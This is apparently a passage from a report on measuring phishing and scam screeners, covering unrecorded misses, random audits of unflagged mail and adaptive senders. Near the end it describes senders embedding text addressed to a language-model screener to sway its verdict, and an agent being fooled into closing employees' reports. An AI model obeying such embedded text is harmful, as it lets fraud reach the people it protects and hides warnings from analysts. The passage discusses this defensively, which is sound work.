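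Conversations that no classifier flags continue as normal. Anthropic searches for missed abuse by grouping conversations by topic, summarising activity across whole accounts and following up outside information. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how outside information led the company to investigate a Cambodian network that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and impersonation scams and may have contacted hundreds of people. The lead came from WhatsApp, which had seen a different part of the operation.

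According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them. But OpenAI can count only the scam activity it recognises. If it recognises half of that activity, the true ratio is at most 1.5 to 1.

### Misses that nobody records

In all these settings, organisations learn much more about the messages they flag than about the ones they pass. Suppose a company receives 100,000 messages, 300 of them fraudulent, and a model catches 60% of the fraud. Reviewers check the flagged messages and confirm 180 frauds. If recipients report the rest at the rate found in the study by Lain and colleagues, the company learns of roughly 11 of the 120 frauds the model missed. It would then count 180 of 191 known frauds as caught, an apparent hit rate of 94%.

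Checking only flagged messages therefore makes the model look better than it is. If the company then retrains the model on these records and treats every unreported message as legitimate, it teaches the model to pass the 109 frauds that nobody noticed. Larger collections also leave out frauds that nobody noticed. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026) draws on 3.8 million phishing emails, all of which someone had suspected and submitted.

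The company can estimate how many frauds the model misses with a random audit. It draws a random sample of unflagged messages, has someone investigate each one without seeing the model's classification, and scales the result up to all unflagged mail. In the example, a sample of 2,000 would contain two or three frauds on average, with a 9% chance of containing none. Estimating the number of misses to within about 30% would require about 33,000 messages, which would take more than 200 hours to investigate at the NEST-Phish participants' pace.

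The auditor can also raise false alarms. Wrongly flagging just 1% of the honest messages in the sample of 2,000 would add about 20 false alarms to the two or three real frauds. Each suspected miss therefore needs outside confirmation, such as a call to the supposed sender.

None of the suppliers describes a random audit of unflagged mail. The nearest example is Bono's random sample of 93 emails reported by employees, which experts investigated closely to establish their true status. Such a sample can reveal reports that the agent wrongly closed, but not phishing that no employee reported. Auditing closed reports also takes much less work than auditing unflagged mail. At the 80% hit rate that Bono modelled, about 2.7% of closed reports would be malicious, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about 27. An employer could audit closed reports every few months and use simulated phishing, as Lain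 and colleagues did, to estimate how much phishing its staff leave unreported. The employer knows which simulated messages are phishing, but they test only the tricks it has thought of.

### Senders who adapt

Even a careful audit goes out of date, because senders change their messages in response to the screener. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* notes that phishing emails routinely contain material that is hidden from the reader and intended for detection software. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that determined attackers continually test its safeguards. The PhishNChips results suggest that a screener is especially vulnerable to such changes if it depends on one known cue. Adaptation may have contributed to ScamShield's lower scores, but changes to the app or to how the team measured the scores may also have contributed.

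Suppliers also have reason to publish less if they fear that attackers will adapt. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026) declined in a parliamentary answer to reveal how well a government deepfake detector performs, saying that malicious actors could exploit the information. This is a strong reason to withhold details of which fakes get through, but a weaker one to withhold overall hit and false-alarm rates, which buyers need and which are of little use to attackers.

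The sender of a message can also influence a language model's verdict by including text addressed to the model. According to *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, telling the model to treat everything it reads as data does not fully prevent this. The paper recommends testing such systems against an attacker who can try repeatedly and adjust.

Text written to sway a model does not sway a person in the same way, which is one of the better reasons to keep people involved. An employee may find a message odd for reasons the sender never tested against. But if an agent can close the employee's report before anyone reads it, a sender who fools the agent also keeps the employee's warning from reaching an analyst. An employer can reduce that risk by sending a random share of closed reports to an analyst who does not know the agent's verdict, and by requiring a person to approve the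 closing of any report about a payment or a password.
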